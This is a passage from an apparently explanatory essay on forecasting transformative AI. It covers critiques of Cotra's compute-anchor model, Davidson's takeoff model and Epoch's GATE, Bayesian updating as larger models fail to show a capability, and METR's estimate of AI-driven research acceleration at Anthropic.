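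A slowdown also affects how a forecaster's confidence changes over time. A reader asked AI Futures Project whether another year of data should reduce its uncertainty about the Automated Coder. One of the developers replied that it should on average, but evidence against early dates could increase it. If AI turns out to be further away than expected, more of the probability falls in years when compute and the research workforce are growing slowly, which spreads it over more years. In the table row with the most severe slowdown, a 1 OOM error in a high threshold shifts the date by almost four years, whereas the same error before the slowdown shifts it by one year.

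### Whether the forecast only restates hardware progress

nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's elaborate model was mostly a wrapper around the assumption that Moore's law, the long decline in the cost of computing, would continue. If computing gets cheap enough, somebody can eventually afford any of the anchors, even a rerun of evolution. Astral Codex Ten answered that this was one background assumption among many, like the assumption that no meteor hits the Earth first, and that the model did useful work once you granted it. The comparison is weak. Meteor strikes are very rare, while a slowdown in hardware is one of the likelier things to happen over several decades.

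nostalgebraist's own numbers give a better idea of how far the objection goes. With no improvement in hardware prices after 2025, Cotra's model still gave transformative AI a 34% chance by 2100, because spending and algorithms kept growing. A roughly 900-fold improvement raised the chance to 52%, and Cotra's full projection, an improvement of nearly 9 million-fold, raised it to 78%. Each OOM of cheaper hardware therefore added about 6 percentage points, which is what a nearly flat threshold distribution implies. Hardware supplied more than half of the final probability, but it took almost 7 OOM of progress to do it.

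Hardware matters less over the next few decades. A price that halves every 2.5 years adds 0.12 OOM a year, which is about 30% of Cotra's growth rate after 2025. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* argued that a halving time of 3.5 years would fit the previous decade better. That change lowers the total growth rate by less than 10%, so the median moves by only a few years.

The objection is strongest against using the model to bound timelines. Karnofsky still valued the method for this purpose, though he agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard, partly because he thought even the most demanding anchors would probably become affordable this century. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* replied that this follows mainly from Cotra's optimistic hardware projection, and that under her conservative settings compute doesn't come very close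 to the evolution anchor by 2100.

A commenter there added another reason for doubt. The cost of a leading chip factory doubles about every four years and the world economy about every 25, so at those rates a single factory would cost the world's annual output by around 2080. Someone else pointed out that factories have also become more productive, which has kept the cost per chip fairly steady, but a steady cost per chip doesn't help if nobody can afford the factory.

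nostalgebraist also made a broader complaint, which has held up better than the one about Moore's law. A complicated model can depend on one or two inputs that its author barely examined. Cotra had said openly that of the model's four main components she had spent the least time on algorithmic progress, and nostalgebraist thought she had spent her time on the wrong things. The variance formula only half supports this. The threshold was by far the largest source of spread, so it deserved a lot of work. But nobody could narrow it much, whereas a few more weeks on growth rates might have improved the central date.

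### Growth rates entered as fixed numbers

Marius Hobbhahn thought Cotra's model was overconfident because it treated the price of compute and the efficiency of algorithms as single values instead of distributions that change over time. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* had made much the same point. Its author had believed before 2020 that AI was very roughly 10 to 100 years away, and concluded that the model would barely narrow that range if it properly accounted for uncertainty about growth. One reader replied that extra uncertainty thickens both the early and late tails, so accepting the criticism should make very early AI seem more likely.

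The worked example shows the size of these effects. Growth is centred on 0.56 OOM a year in the first three rows, and one standard deviation multiplies or divides that rate by the factor shown.

| Growth rate | Chance of arrival by the start of 2030 | Chance of arrival after the start of 2060 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.56 | 5% | under 1% |
| Uncertain by a factor of 1.2 | 6% | 3% |
| Uncertain by a factor of 1.65 | 12% | 14% |
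| Fixed at 1.03 | 29% | 0% |

Both tails thicken, and the median hardly moves. With modest uncertainty about growth, the changes are small, as the variance formula predicts for such a wide threshold distribution. They become important when growth could easily be 65% higher than expected, which would have been a sensible allowance in 2020. Cotra had taken her algorithmic growth rate mainly from six image classifiers and then lowered it by judgement. The growth of the following years would have been a three-standard-deviation surprise with an uncertainty factor of 1.2, but an ordinary one with a factor of 1.65.

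Astral Codex Ten adds that if the growth rates had been distributions, as Hobbhahn proposed, a formal sensitivity analysis could have flagged them as crucial. Cotra tested her assumptions informally and gave readers tools to change them, but the published ranges left less than a 10% chance of AI arriving as early as many forecasters now expect. Hobbhahn's own revision of the model also kept the growth rates fixed, and he widened his personal forecast by hand to compensate.

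Even the widest growth distribution in the table gives only a 12% chance of arrival by 2030, compared with 29% for a fixed rate of 1.03. It recovers less than a third of the difference because part of its probability is on growth slower than 0.56, which makes early arrival less likely.

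## Modeling many thresholds at once in takeoff models

The forecasts so far have used a single threshold and assumed that AI's progress towards it doesn't change how fast effective compute grows. But AI that could do a fifth of the world's cognitive work would be worth roughly $10 trillion a year, and some of that work is AI research. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) therefore gives each share of cognitive tasks its own threshold and lets effective compute grow faster as AI passes each one. In its Full Takeoff Model, takeoff is the time AI takes to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them.

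### A curve of thresholds

The highest threshold is the compute required for full automation. Davidson's best guess of 10^36 FLOP is 1 OOM above the median he took from Cotra's biological anchors, because doing every cognitive task is harder than transforming the economy. For his simulations, he shifted Cotra's whole distribution up by 1 OOM, cut the probability of needing more compute than evolution from 10% to 4%, and drew the requirement from the result. With the bell-curve version of Cotra's mixture, the 10th percentile is roughly 10^31 FLOP and the 90th is above 10^41.

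The other main input is the effective FLOP gap, the ratio of the effective compute needed to automate 100% of cognitive tasks to that needed to automate 20%. Davidson's best guess is 10,000, or 4 OOM, but he considers anything from about 1 to 8 OOM plausible. He goes through the evidence in his full *Takeoff speeds report*.

Comparisons between brains suggest a small gap. A 10% larger brain goes with about 4.5 extra IQ points, so a tenfold increase, which is about 24 steps of 10%, would add about 110 points if the relationship held that far. Davidson thinks that would be enough to go from doing under a fifth of economic tasks to nearly all of them. Training a model ten times as large takes about 100 times as much compute, so the gap would be 2 OOM. But these comparisons treat intelligence as a single scale, and computers can't be placed on one, since a calculator can multiply seven-digit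 numbers and may still be far less capable than a person who can't do that in their head.

If AI has large advantages at some tasks, it could automate 20% of all tasks long before the rest. In one extrapolation of GPT models' benchmark scores, the easiest test reached 90% about 4 OOM before the hardest, and Davidson expects paid work to vary more than language tests. Horizon length could widen the gap further. If the easier tasks need feedback every ten seconds in training and the hardest only once a month, that difference alone accounts for about 5 OOM.

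On the other hand, partly automating a job can be nearly as hard as automating all of it. Davidson imagines 100 small tasks, where each job requires 90 of them, and supposes that AI is no help with a job until it can do 80 of its 90 tasks. If AI learns the tasks one at a time in random order, it starts to help with most jobs only shortly before it can do them completely, which is a reason to expect a smaller gap.

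The gap also depends on the requirement. The largest training run at the time had used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so a requirement of 10^30 would be only 5.5 OOM higher. In that case, Davidson would guess a gap of 2 to 3 OOM. For requirements of 10^38 or more, he would guess 5 to 6 OOM.

The model's code calculates the other thresholds from these two inputs. Let R be the requirement and u the seventh root of the gap. With a gap of 10,000, u is about 3.7, or 0.57 OOM.

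| Share of cognitive tasks | Formula | Threshold in the best guess |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | R | 10^36 FLOP |
| 50% | R / u^4 | 10^33.7 |
| 20% | R / u^7 | 10^32 |
| 10% | R / u^8.5 | 10^31.1 |
| 5% | R / u^9.5 | 10^30.6 |
| Start of automation | R / u^10.5 | 10^30 |

Between these points, the automated share rises linearly with the log of compute. Each OOM adds more to the share than the one before. The first OOM after the 5% point adds about 10 percentage points, and the final OOM adds 22.

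### How automation speeds up compute growth

Automation can raise algorithmic efficiency, FLOP per dollar and the number of dollars spent on the largest run, all of which increase effective compute.

When AI takes over half of all tasks, people can put twice as much effort into the other half. If AI at least matches what people used to produce on its half, output doubles. With unlimited AI labour, output could rise further, though the tasks that still need people would hold it back. For an automated share f, Davidson's best guess about this bottleneck puts the increase in output between

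1 / (1 − f) and 1 / (1 − f)³.

Automating 20% of tasks therefore multiplies output by 1.25 to 1.95, and automating 75% multiplies it by 4 to 64.

*Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out separate production functions for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each uses capital, labour and effective compute. When the largest training run passes a threshold, AI takes over more tasks in all three areas. The economy then has more money to spend on chips, and researchers improve chips and algorithms faster. Training runs therefore grow faster and reach the next threshold sooner.

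Investment also changes abruptly. Davidson assumes that investors "wake up" to AI's potential when it can readily automate 6% of tasks, which his best guess places at 10^30.7 FLOP. The share of the world's computing power used for the largest training run then triples each year until it reaches a cap, and inputs to hardware research grow by 17% a year instead of 4%. Davidson estimates from past data that each doubling of cumulative research spending produces about five doublings of FLOP per dollar, but only 1.25 doublings of algorithmic efficiency.

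A small calculation shows roughly how much the feedback matters. It assumes that effective compute would grow by 0.5 OOM a year without automation, and that automating a share f of tasks multiplies that rate by 1 / (1 − f), the lower of the two increases above. Between the 20% and 50% thresholds, people do 65% of tasks on average, so those 1.7 OOM take 1.7 × 0.65 / 0.5, or 2.2 years. Between 50% and 100%, people do 25% on average, and the remaining 2.3 OOM take 1.1 years. Takeoff lasts 3.4 years instead of the 8 it would take at a constant rate. This leaves out diminishing returns to research, which would slow takeoff, and the extra output from abundant AI labour, which would speed it up, but the reduction is still close to the roughly 2.5-fold speedup in Davidson's simulations.

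With this feedback, the date of full automation depends on where the 5%, 20% and 50% thresholds lie, because they affect how fast effective compute grows on the way. A forecaster therefore has to draw the whole curve and simulate the path of effective compute, rather than draw a single threshold and divide it by a growth rate drawn from another distribution. The forecaster then counts how many simulations reach full automation by a given year.

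Davidson's comparison with Cotra's model shows the effect on dates:

| Requirement | Gap | Date in Cotra's model | Date in Davidson's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 10^33 FLOP | 3 OOM | 2043 | 2038 |
| about 10^36 | 4 OOM | 2050 | 2044 |
| about 10^39 | 6 OOM | 2062 | 2050 |

An extra 6 OOM delays arrival by 19 years in Cotra's model but only 12 in Davidson's. Davidson attributes about six years of the overall shift to help from earlier AI systems, and about two to faster growth in spending. The table understates the shift, because Cotra's dates are for transformative AI and Davidson's are for the harder milestone of automating all cognitive work.

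### How Davidson gets three years

Davidson first estimated the length of takeoff without automation. Developers could cover about 1 OOM of the gap quickly by using a larger share of the world's chips for one run. The other 3 OOM would take about eight years at 0.4 OOM a year. Modeling investment in more detail, with additional bottlenecks, raised the estimate to about 12 years, and adding automation cut it to 5.

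He then ran 10,000 simulations with randomly drawn inputs. If a draw implied that existing AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research and development, he drew every input again except the requirement. Draws that combined a low requirement with a large gap often failed this test, so the median gap fell to 3.3 OOM and the median takeoff to about four years. Some simulations also assumed that AI research is easier to automate than the rest of the economy, which reduced the median takeoff to 2.9 years, with a 10th percentile of 0.8 years and a 90th percentile of 12.5 years.

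*Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median of 3.6 years instead, so the first decimal place means little. Davidson ran five scenarios with and without automation, and automation shortened takeoff by factors of 1.7 to 4.5.

Davidson adjusted the results by eye to allow for sudden jumps in capability, which would shorten takeoff, and delays in deployment, which would lengthen it. His own median was still three years, but he widened the 10th–90th percentile range to 0.3–20 years.

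### A harder goal that brings early automation forward

A critique posted on the EA Forum identified a strange consequence of the spacing between thresholds. Suppose someone accepts Davidson's best guess, then decides that the hardest tasks are harder than he thought. They might still expect language models to automate 20% of tasks at 10^32 FLOP, but think that the rest will need reinforcement learning on a huge scale. (AlphaStar took about 4 OOM more training compute than GPT-1, despite having a similar number of parameters.) They raise the requirement for full automation to 10^39 FLOP and widen the gap between the two thresholds to 7 OOM, which keeps the 20% threshold where it was.

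In Davidson's code, u is now exactly 10. The 5% threshold is now 9.5 OOM below the requirement, at 10^29.5 FLOP instead of 10^30.6. Investors wake up about two and a half years earlier, even though nothing in this person's reasoning implied that the easy tasks are easier.

The early thresholds can fall even when the 20% threshold rises. Kokotajlo used a requirement of 3 × 10^29 FLOP and a gap of 2 OOM. If he raised these to 10^33 FLOP and 5 OOM, the 20% threshold would rise from 10^27.5 to 10^28 FLOP, but the wake-up threshold would fall from 10^26.8 to 10^26.4 FLOP.

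The critic's alternative sets each threshold below 20% at a fixed fraction of the 20% threshold. The 10% threshold is about 14% of it, the 5% threshold is 3.7% and automation starts at 1%. The 50% threshold is a weighted average of the 20% and 100% thresholds, with about half a percent of the weight on the latter. These numbers reproduce Davidson's best guess, but the two curves separate when the goal becomes harder:

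| Share of cognitive tasks | 10^39 FLOP and a 7 OOM gap, Davidson's spacing | Same inputs, critic's spacing |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10^39 | 10^39 |
| 50% | 10^35 | 10^36.7 |
| 20% | 10^32 | 10^32 |
| 10% | 10^30.5 | 10^31.1 |
| 5% | 10^29.5 | 10^30.6 |

With the critic's spacing, the early thresholds stay where they were in the best guess. Takeoff lasts 11 years instead of about 8.6, mainly because AI needs much more compute to reach 50%.

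The critic also tried the opposite case, in which an algorithmic trick takes AI from 20% to 100% almost immediately at about 10^32 FLOP. With almost no gap, Davidson's code puts every threshold near 10^32, so early automation becomes harder. Investors wake up three years later than in the best guess, and full automation arrives only a little over a year sooner. With the critic's spacing, investors wake up on the same date as in the best guess, and full automation arrives 3.4 years sooner.

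Davidson commented on the critique before its publication. According to the critic, he replied to the alternative spacing by arguing that if tasks are close together above 20%, they should, other things equal, also be closer together below it. That inference is reasonable for someone who has changed their mind about how varied tasks are in general, but it doesn't apply when the new evidence is only about the hardest tasks.

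In *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson had already said that the spacing didn't match his own views. The code makes the gap between roughly 1% and 20% half as large as the gap between 20% and 100%, but he thought it was probably at least as large. In his example, the requirement is 10^30 FLOP and the gap between 20% and 100% is 4 OOM, so if the two gaps were equal, AI would have been able to do 1% of tasks at about 10^22 FLOP. Developers had already done much larger runs, yet AI wasn't earning close to the $500 billion a year that 1% of tasks would be worth.

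That explains why he wanted closer spacing for low requirements, but halving the lower gap doesn't fully solve the problem. In the same example, his code still starts automation at 10^24 FLOP, below the largest run of the time. With a requirement of 10^36, equal gaps would put the 1% threshold at about 10^28, which didn't pose this problem in 2023. When the critic changed the spacing to match Davidson's stated view, full automation came a little over two years sooner in the model. So in the central case, the spacing chosen for convenience moved the date about as much as some of the inputs Davidson had argued for in detail.

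### Epoch AI's GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) uses a simpler curve inside a larger model of the economy. Its default requirement for full automation is 10^36.5 FLOP, also based on Cotra's report, and users can vary it from 10^33 to 10^41. GATE defines the gap as a fraction of the distance between the largest training run at the start of the simulation and the full-automation requirement, whereas Davidson defines it as a number of OOM.

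The default fraction is 0.55. Epoch AI chose it by assuming that substantial automation could begin within a decade, during which training compute would grow by about 5 OOM. The simulation starts in 2025 with a training run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 10.8 OOM below the requirement, so the gap is 0.55 × 10.8, or 5.9 OOM. Automation stays at its initial 10% until effective compute reaches 10^30.6 FLOP, then rises by 15 percentage points per OOM until it reaches 100%.

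Using a fraction largely avoids the problem the critic found. If a user raises the requirement to 10^39 FLOP and keeps the same fraction, automation starts to rise at 10^31.7 FLOP, so a harder goal delays early automation. A milder form of the problem returns if the user adjusts the fraction to keep the 20% threshold fixed. Automation then starts to rise about 0.3 OOM earlier, because a straight line that is flatter above 20% is also flatter below it.

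GATE's requirement may have a mismatched base year. Epoch AI sets algorithmic efficiency to 1 at the start of 2025, while Cotra's estimate assumes 2020 algorithms. If Epoch AI took Cotra's figure without converting it, the default requirement is too high by five years of algorithmic progress, or about 2 OOM if efficiency grows 2.7-fold a year.

GATE mainly adds an explanation of investment. Davidson assumes spending accelerates at 6% automation. GATE has an imaginary planner who divides the world's output each year between consumption, ordinary capital, chips, hardware research and software research to make people as well off as possible over time. The planner also decides how much compute to use for training and how much for running models. Building the stock of chips quickly costs extra, so even a planner who expects a huge payoff can't buy 5 OOM of compute at once.

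AI in the 2025 version raises output, and the planner can spend part of the increase on research, but AI doesn't do research itself, so the feedback is narrower than Davidson's. The planner also invests more in research than companies would, because it counts the benefits to everyone else. An optional setting corrects for this by dividing the apparent return on research by a factor that defaults to eight.

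In another setting, the planner is uncertain how far automation can go. The planner considers several curves that are identical at first. One continues to 100% and the others level off at lower shares. As training runs grow, the planner rules out each curve that has levelled off too early and rescales the probabilities of the rest. This allows for the possibility that no amount of compute is enough for full automation, but the planner is always certain how much compute full automation would take if it is possible.

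GATE produces yearly paths for world output, consumption, investment, the largest training run and the share of tasks automated. Users can change the inputs in an online version and compare the results, which helps them explore how a given curve would affect the economy. GATE adds little evidence about where the thresholds are, since its requirement also comes from Cotra.

### What depends on location and what on spacing

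Forecasters need to estimate the requirement as well as the gap to predict how long takeoff will last. When Davidson varied one input at a time, the requirement affected takeoff speed more than any other input, and the gap came second. A low requirement limits how large the gap can be. It also means that developers are still using a small share of the world's chips when takeoff begins, so they can scale up quickly.

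He repeated the simulations with a much lower distribution for the requirement:

| Result | Median requirement about 10^36 FLOP | Median requirement about 10^31 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Median date of full automation | 2043 | 2034 |
| Takeoff, 10th percentile | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |
| Takeoff, median | 2.9 years | 1.7 years |
| Takeoff, 90th percentile | 12.5 years | 6.1 years |

Lowering the median requirement by 5 OOM brings full automation forward by almost ten years but shortens the median takeoff by only 1.2 years. The two changes are similar in proportion, since the wait for full automation, counted from mid-2023, falls by about half and takeoff becomes about 40% shorter. In both cases takeoff would probably last years rather than decades, but predicting whether it would last one year or three still depends on knowing roughly where the requirement is. The calendar dates also depend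 on growth rates that later proved much too low.

The spacing between 20% and 100% matters less than the size of the gap. The small calculation from earlier gives these takeoff lengths, in years, when the 50% threshold moves within the gap:

| Position of the 50% threshold | Gap of 1 OOM | Gap of 4 OOM | Gap of 8 OOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the way up | 0.7 | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| Davidson's position (three-sevenths) | 0.8 | 3.4 | 6.7 |
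| Three-quarters of the way up | 1.1 | 4.4 | 8.8 |

Moving the 50% threshold from low to high in the gap makes takeoff 57% longer. Changing the gap itself from one end of Davidson's plausible range to the other makes takeoff eight times as long.

The spacing of thresholds below 20% automation has little to do with how much effective compute separates the start of takeoff from its end, but it affects when investors wake up to AI's potential and when AI first speeds up research. Forecasts of those early milestones therefore depend heavily on a part of the curve whose shape Davidson chose partly for convenience.

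Davidson also concluded that, for a fixed requirement, a slower takeoff means earlier full automation, because a wider gap lowers the 20% threshold and AI starts helping with research sooner. This also holds with the critic's spacing, but only if the other inputs stay the same. The critic objected that whatever makes takeoff slow could also change those inputs. For instance, if late tasks are hard to automate, AI labour may also be a poor substitute for human researchers. The critic started from Davidson's best guess, widened the gap to 7 OOM, made AI and human research labour less interchangeable, and removed the option of using extra running time to make up for a smaller training run. Full automation then came later.

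Very slow takeoffs raise a similar problem. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson reports finding it hard to get a takeoff of more than ten years without a requirement of at least 10^38 FLOP. The critic suggests that one could also happen with a moderate compute requirement, if AI automated the easy tasks and then ran short of good data for the rest, causing investors to pull back. Neither Davidson's model nor GATE includes data as an input, so their simulations can't show how likely that is.

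## Updating the distribution as larger models arrive

Grok 4 took more than 1,000 times as much compute to train as GPT-3 but did not transform the economy. When a larger model turns out to lack a capability, forecasters can use Bayes' rule to work out how much to change their probability distribution over the capability's compute threshold.

Let p(θ) be the probability a forecaster gave to a threshold of 10^θ FLOP before seeing the new model, and L(θ) the chance of seeing the model fail if the threshold lay there. The updated probability is

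p(θ) × L(θ) / Z,

where Z is the sum of p(θ) × L(θ) over every possible θ. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 100% again.

In the simplest case, developers train a model with 10^x FLOP of effective compute and find out at once whether it has the capability. With a threshold at or below 10^x, the model would have succeeded. So L is 0 up to x and 1 above it, and the forecaster deletes all the probability up to x and scales up the rest. This is truncation. A second failure at the same level changes nothing, because no probability remains there to delete. (If success depends partly on luck in training, as in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, L doesn't drop all the way to 0, and repeated failures do add something.)

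### How far failure moves the forecast

The earlier date calculations used a bell curve centered on 10^35 FLOP, with a standard deviation of 4 orders of magnitude (OOM). If every model up to 10^31 FLOP fails, truncating the curve at that point removes 16% of the probability. The median threshold then rises from 10^35 to 10^35.8 FLOP, and the standard deviation falls from 4 OOM to 3.2 OOM.

The forecaster's median estimate of the compute needed for the capability is now about six times its earlier value. But if the trend started at 10^23, the median remaining distance has fallen from 12 orders of magnitude (OOM) to 4.8. At 1.03 OOM a year, nearly eight years of models failing to show the capability delay the median date by only about nine months.

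Other priors update differently. A log-uniform distribution with the same mean and standard deviation runs from 10^28.1 to 10^41.9. Once the failures reach its lower end, each further OOM of failure raises the median by half an OOM and so shrinks the remaining distance by half an OOM. With Davidson's semi-informative prior, the remaining distance to even odds of success starts at m OOM and grows by one OOM with each OOM of failure.

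The table gives the median threshold as a power of ten, with the remaining distance in brackets. All three priors start with a median of 35.

| Failure up to | Bell curve | Log-uniform | Semi-informative, m = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 35.0 (12.0) | 35.0 (12.0) | 35 (12) |
| 10^31 | 35.8 (4.8) | 36.5 (5.5) | 51 (20) |
| 10^35 | 37.7 (2.7) | 38.5 (3.5) | 59 (24) |
| 10^39 | 40.6 (1.6) | 40.5 (1.5) | 67 (28) |

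The bell curve and the log-uniform distribution stay close together because both put little or no probability far above 10^42. The semi-informative prior has a long upper tail, so failure mostly shifts probability to much higher compute levels. Forecasters choose the tail before seeing any failures, and that choice largely determines whether failure makes the capability look nearer or further away.

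Any probability assigned to "no amount of compute is enough" also grows with each failure. If the forecaster with the bell curve initially assigns it 10%, that rises to 12% after models up to 10^31 have failed and to 41% after models up to 10^39 have failed.

### Cotra's gentler truncation

In 2020, Cotra wanted to exclude thresholds that companies could already afford to reach, including some that nobody had tried. AlphaStar, the most compute-intensive training run of 2019, used about 10^23 FLOP and cost about $1 million. Companies would have spent far more if they had expected a large profit. She reasoned that if a few more orders of magnitude of compute were enough, somebody would probably have already trained a transformative model, or at least one with a massive economic impact.

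This argument gets weaker as the run gets more expensive. Cotra therefore kept none of the probability below 10^23 FLOP and all of it above 10^27. Between those points, the share she kept rose linearly with log compute, so she kept a quarter at 10^24 and half at 10^25. This removed about 30% of the probability under the lifetime hypothesis, about 10% under the short-horizon hypothesis and less than 5% under each of the others.

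A hypothesis that loses probability this way should also lose weight in the mixture. If hypothesis i has weight w_i and a share s_i of its probability survives, its new weight is

w_i × s_i / (w_1 × s_1 + w_2 × s_2 + …).

For example, suppose two hypotheses start with equal weight. One puts 99% of its probability on compute levels that models have since reached without showing the capability, and the other puts almost none there. A forecaster who truncates each curve separately and keeps the weights equal would still give the first hypothesis a 50% chance, even though only 1% of its original probability remains. The formula cuts its weight to about 1%.

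The mistake is easy to make because a truncated curve looks taller after rescaling. Cotra warned readers about this and used her judgement to allow for it when choosing her weights. Her final weights of 5% for the lifetime hypothesis and 20% for the short horizon correspond to about 7% and 21% before truncation. She also described the update against the lifetime hypothesis as almost a factor of two, but losing 30% of its probability implies a factor of only 1.4.

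### Rerunning the mixture at 10^29 FLOP

To repeat the exercise with recent models, a forecaster has to convert the models' training compute into 2020 terms. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, five years after GPT-3. Astral Codex Ten puts algorithmic progress over that period at 200% a year. At that rate, efficiency triples each year and grows 243-fold in five years, so Grok 4 tested a threshold of about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. At the 30% a year that Cotra had assumed, it would have tested only about 2 × 10^27 FLOP.

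Applying simple truncation at 10^29 to the bell-curve version of her mixture gives:

| Hypothesis | Weight in 2020 | Share above 10^29 FLOP | New weight (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 31% | 2% |
| Short horizon | 20% | 84% | 18% |
| Genome | 10% | 99% | 11% |
| Medium horizon | 30% | over 99% | 32% |
| Long horizon | 15% | 100% | 16% |
| Evolution | 10% | 100% | 11% |
| None of these | 10% | 100% | 11% |

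Six orders of magnitude (OOM) of growth without transformative AI removes only 7% of the probability. The median threshold rises from 10^34.9 to 10^35.2 FLOP, and the 10th percentile from 10^29.8 to 10^30.9. There is a less than 5% chance that one more OOM is enough, and a 19% chance that three more are. Cotra's lifetime curve has a longer upper tail than the bell curve used here, so it would lose somewhat less probability.

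The update is small because the mixture had assigned a 93% probability to failure at this level. A distribution that wide may change little after a decade of failures, so those failures also do little to confirm it.

Cotra's 4 OOM ramp would be hard to justify now. It allowed for the fact that companies could easily have spent thousands of times more than $1 million, and spending on the largest runs has since risen through much of that range. With a 2 OOM ramp above 10^29, the update removes 11% of the probability and raises the median to about 10^35.5.

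### Deciding which level has failed

The 10^29 figure depends heavily on the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. If efficiency doubled each year instead of tripling, the level tested with Grok 4 was 10^28.2 effective FLOP, and if it grew sixfold, 10^30.6. Across this range, truncation removes 4% to 14% of the mixture. A forecaster who is unsure of the tested level can set L(θ) to the probability that it was below 10^θ, which replaces the sharp cutoff with a gradual one.

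Forecasters also can't carry a truncation in raw FLOP forward from year to year. A failed run of 10^23 FLOP in 2020 doesn't rule out success with the same compute and much better algorithms. Cotra pointed out that distributions for later years might put some probability below the 10^23 FLOP she had excluded.

Developers may need months to find out what a model can do. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted significant gains in usefulness from fairly simple improvements in scaffolding, the software that surrounds a model and organises its work. If r is the chance that a model with the capability has shown it by now, then L for thresholds below the tested level is 1 − r, not 0. With r at 70%, failure up to 10^31 removes 11% of the original bell curve instead of 16%, and leaves a 5% chance that existing models have the capability but nobody has drawn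 it out. As a rough rule, if drawing out a capability usually takes a year, a forecaster should treat only compute levels reached at least a year ago as tested.

Outsiders face a further delay because companies keep some models to themselves. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had on July 15 had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR published this on November 5, almost four months later. A company couldn't hide a doubling of world output, but it could keep quiet for a while about a model that does its researchers' work, so outsiders should set r well below 100% for milestones like that.

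### Partial success

Models that lack the full capability can still do part of it, and this partial success may shift the distribution more than the failure does. In the bell-curve example, the probability that the threshold is at most 10^34 FLOP starts at 40% and falls to 29% after failure up to 10^31. If the latest model then does something that is four times as likely with a threshold below 10^34 as with one above it, the probability rises to 62%. A likelihood ratio of only 1.65 would return it to 40%, cancelling the effect of all the failures.

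The ratio of four is invented, and nobody has a good way to measure the real one. Cotra's framework implied that the models of 2020 should be much less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees. She didn't think this obviously conflicted with what the models could do. Someone who judged GPT-3 to be well ahead of a mouse would have had a reason to shift probability towards lower thresholds, but it isn't clear how to compare a language model with a mouse.

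A lack of partial success is also evidence against a threshold just above the largest training run. One of Cotra's objections to the lifetime hypothesis was that AI would have to go from adding hundreds of billions of dollars of value a year to hundreds of trillions in a very short time. If technologies usually improve more gradually than that, the models of 2020 should already have been much more valuable had the threshold been that close.

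Partial success can also change the trend in effective compute. In its analysis, Redwood Research treats AI that is useful at a lower level of capability as a sign of being further along, and also as a reason to expect faster progress, since some of that usefulness goes into AI research. Only the first is a reason to lower the estimated threshold, because faster research raises effective compute without changing the threshold.

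### When more data widens the range of dates

A particular observation can increase the variance of a forecast, although new data can't increase it on average across everything a forecaster might observe. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that the threshold lies between 10^30 and 10^31 FLOP and a 20% chance that it lies between 10^31 and 10^41, with each probability spread evenly in log compute. If effective compute stands at 10^30 FLOP and grows by one order of magnitude a year, the 10th and 90th percentiles for the date it reaches the threshold are 5.9 years apart.

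If the capability does not arrive within the next year, the forecaster rules out the thresholds that held 80% of the probability. The remaining thresholds run from 10^31 to 10^41, and the range of possible arrival dates widens to eight years. At the start of the year, however, the expected range a year later is only 1.6 years, because there is an 80% chance that the capability will arrive and reduce the range to zero.

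The range can widen when much of the probability lies close to the current level and the rest is spread thinly. It can't widen with a single bell curve and steady growth, because truncation then always reduces the spread. Slower growth makes widening more likely, as the AI Futures Project's developers noted about their own forecasts. If growth in the example halves after 10^31, failure widens the range from about 11 years to 16.

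### Cotra's revision of 2022

Two years after her report, Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040 (Stein-Perlman, 2022, *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*). Truncating the distribution to account for two more years without transformative AI would, by itself, have moved the date slightly later. At the growth rate of 0.4 OOM a year in her original projections, moving the median ten years earlier is equivalent to lowering the threshold by about 4 OOM.

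*Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Cotra had come to think that less capable AI would count as transformative, that training with short horizons might work, and that progress had been surprisingly fast. Only the surprise at fast progress is clearly an update on new evidence. The change in what counts as transformative lowered the capability required, so part of the ten-year shift in her forecast came from forecasting a different event. Her greater confidence in short horizons shifts weight between the hypotheses in her mixture, and could come from new evidence or from more thought about old evidence.

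*Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* also mentions reasons for longer timelines, including possible regulation and the need for massive investment. A commenter on the post argued that it should also have put less weight on the neural network anchors because of DeepMind's Chinchilla results.

Her revised numbers also show that non-arrival can move the median a long way when little probability lies just beyond it. She assigned 35% probability to the years from 2022 to 2036, 15% to the next four years, and only 10% to the whole of the 2040s. If 2030 passes without transformative AI and nothing else changes, her median moves from 2040 to about 2047. The bell curve's median date moved by only nine months after a similar loss of probability, because plenty of its probability lay just beyond the old median.

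### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The largest recent update to the AI Futures Model came from a partial success. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much AI was speeding up the company's research. A small team spent eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen of its staff.

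METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Scores on Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

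METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

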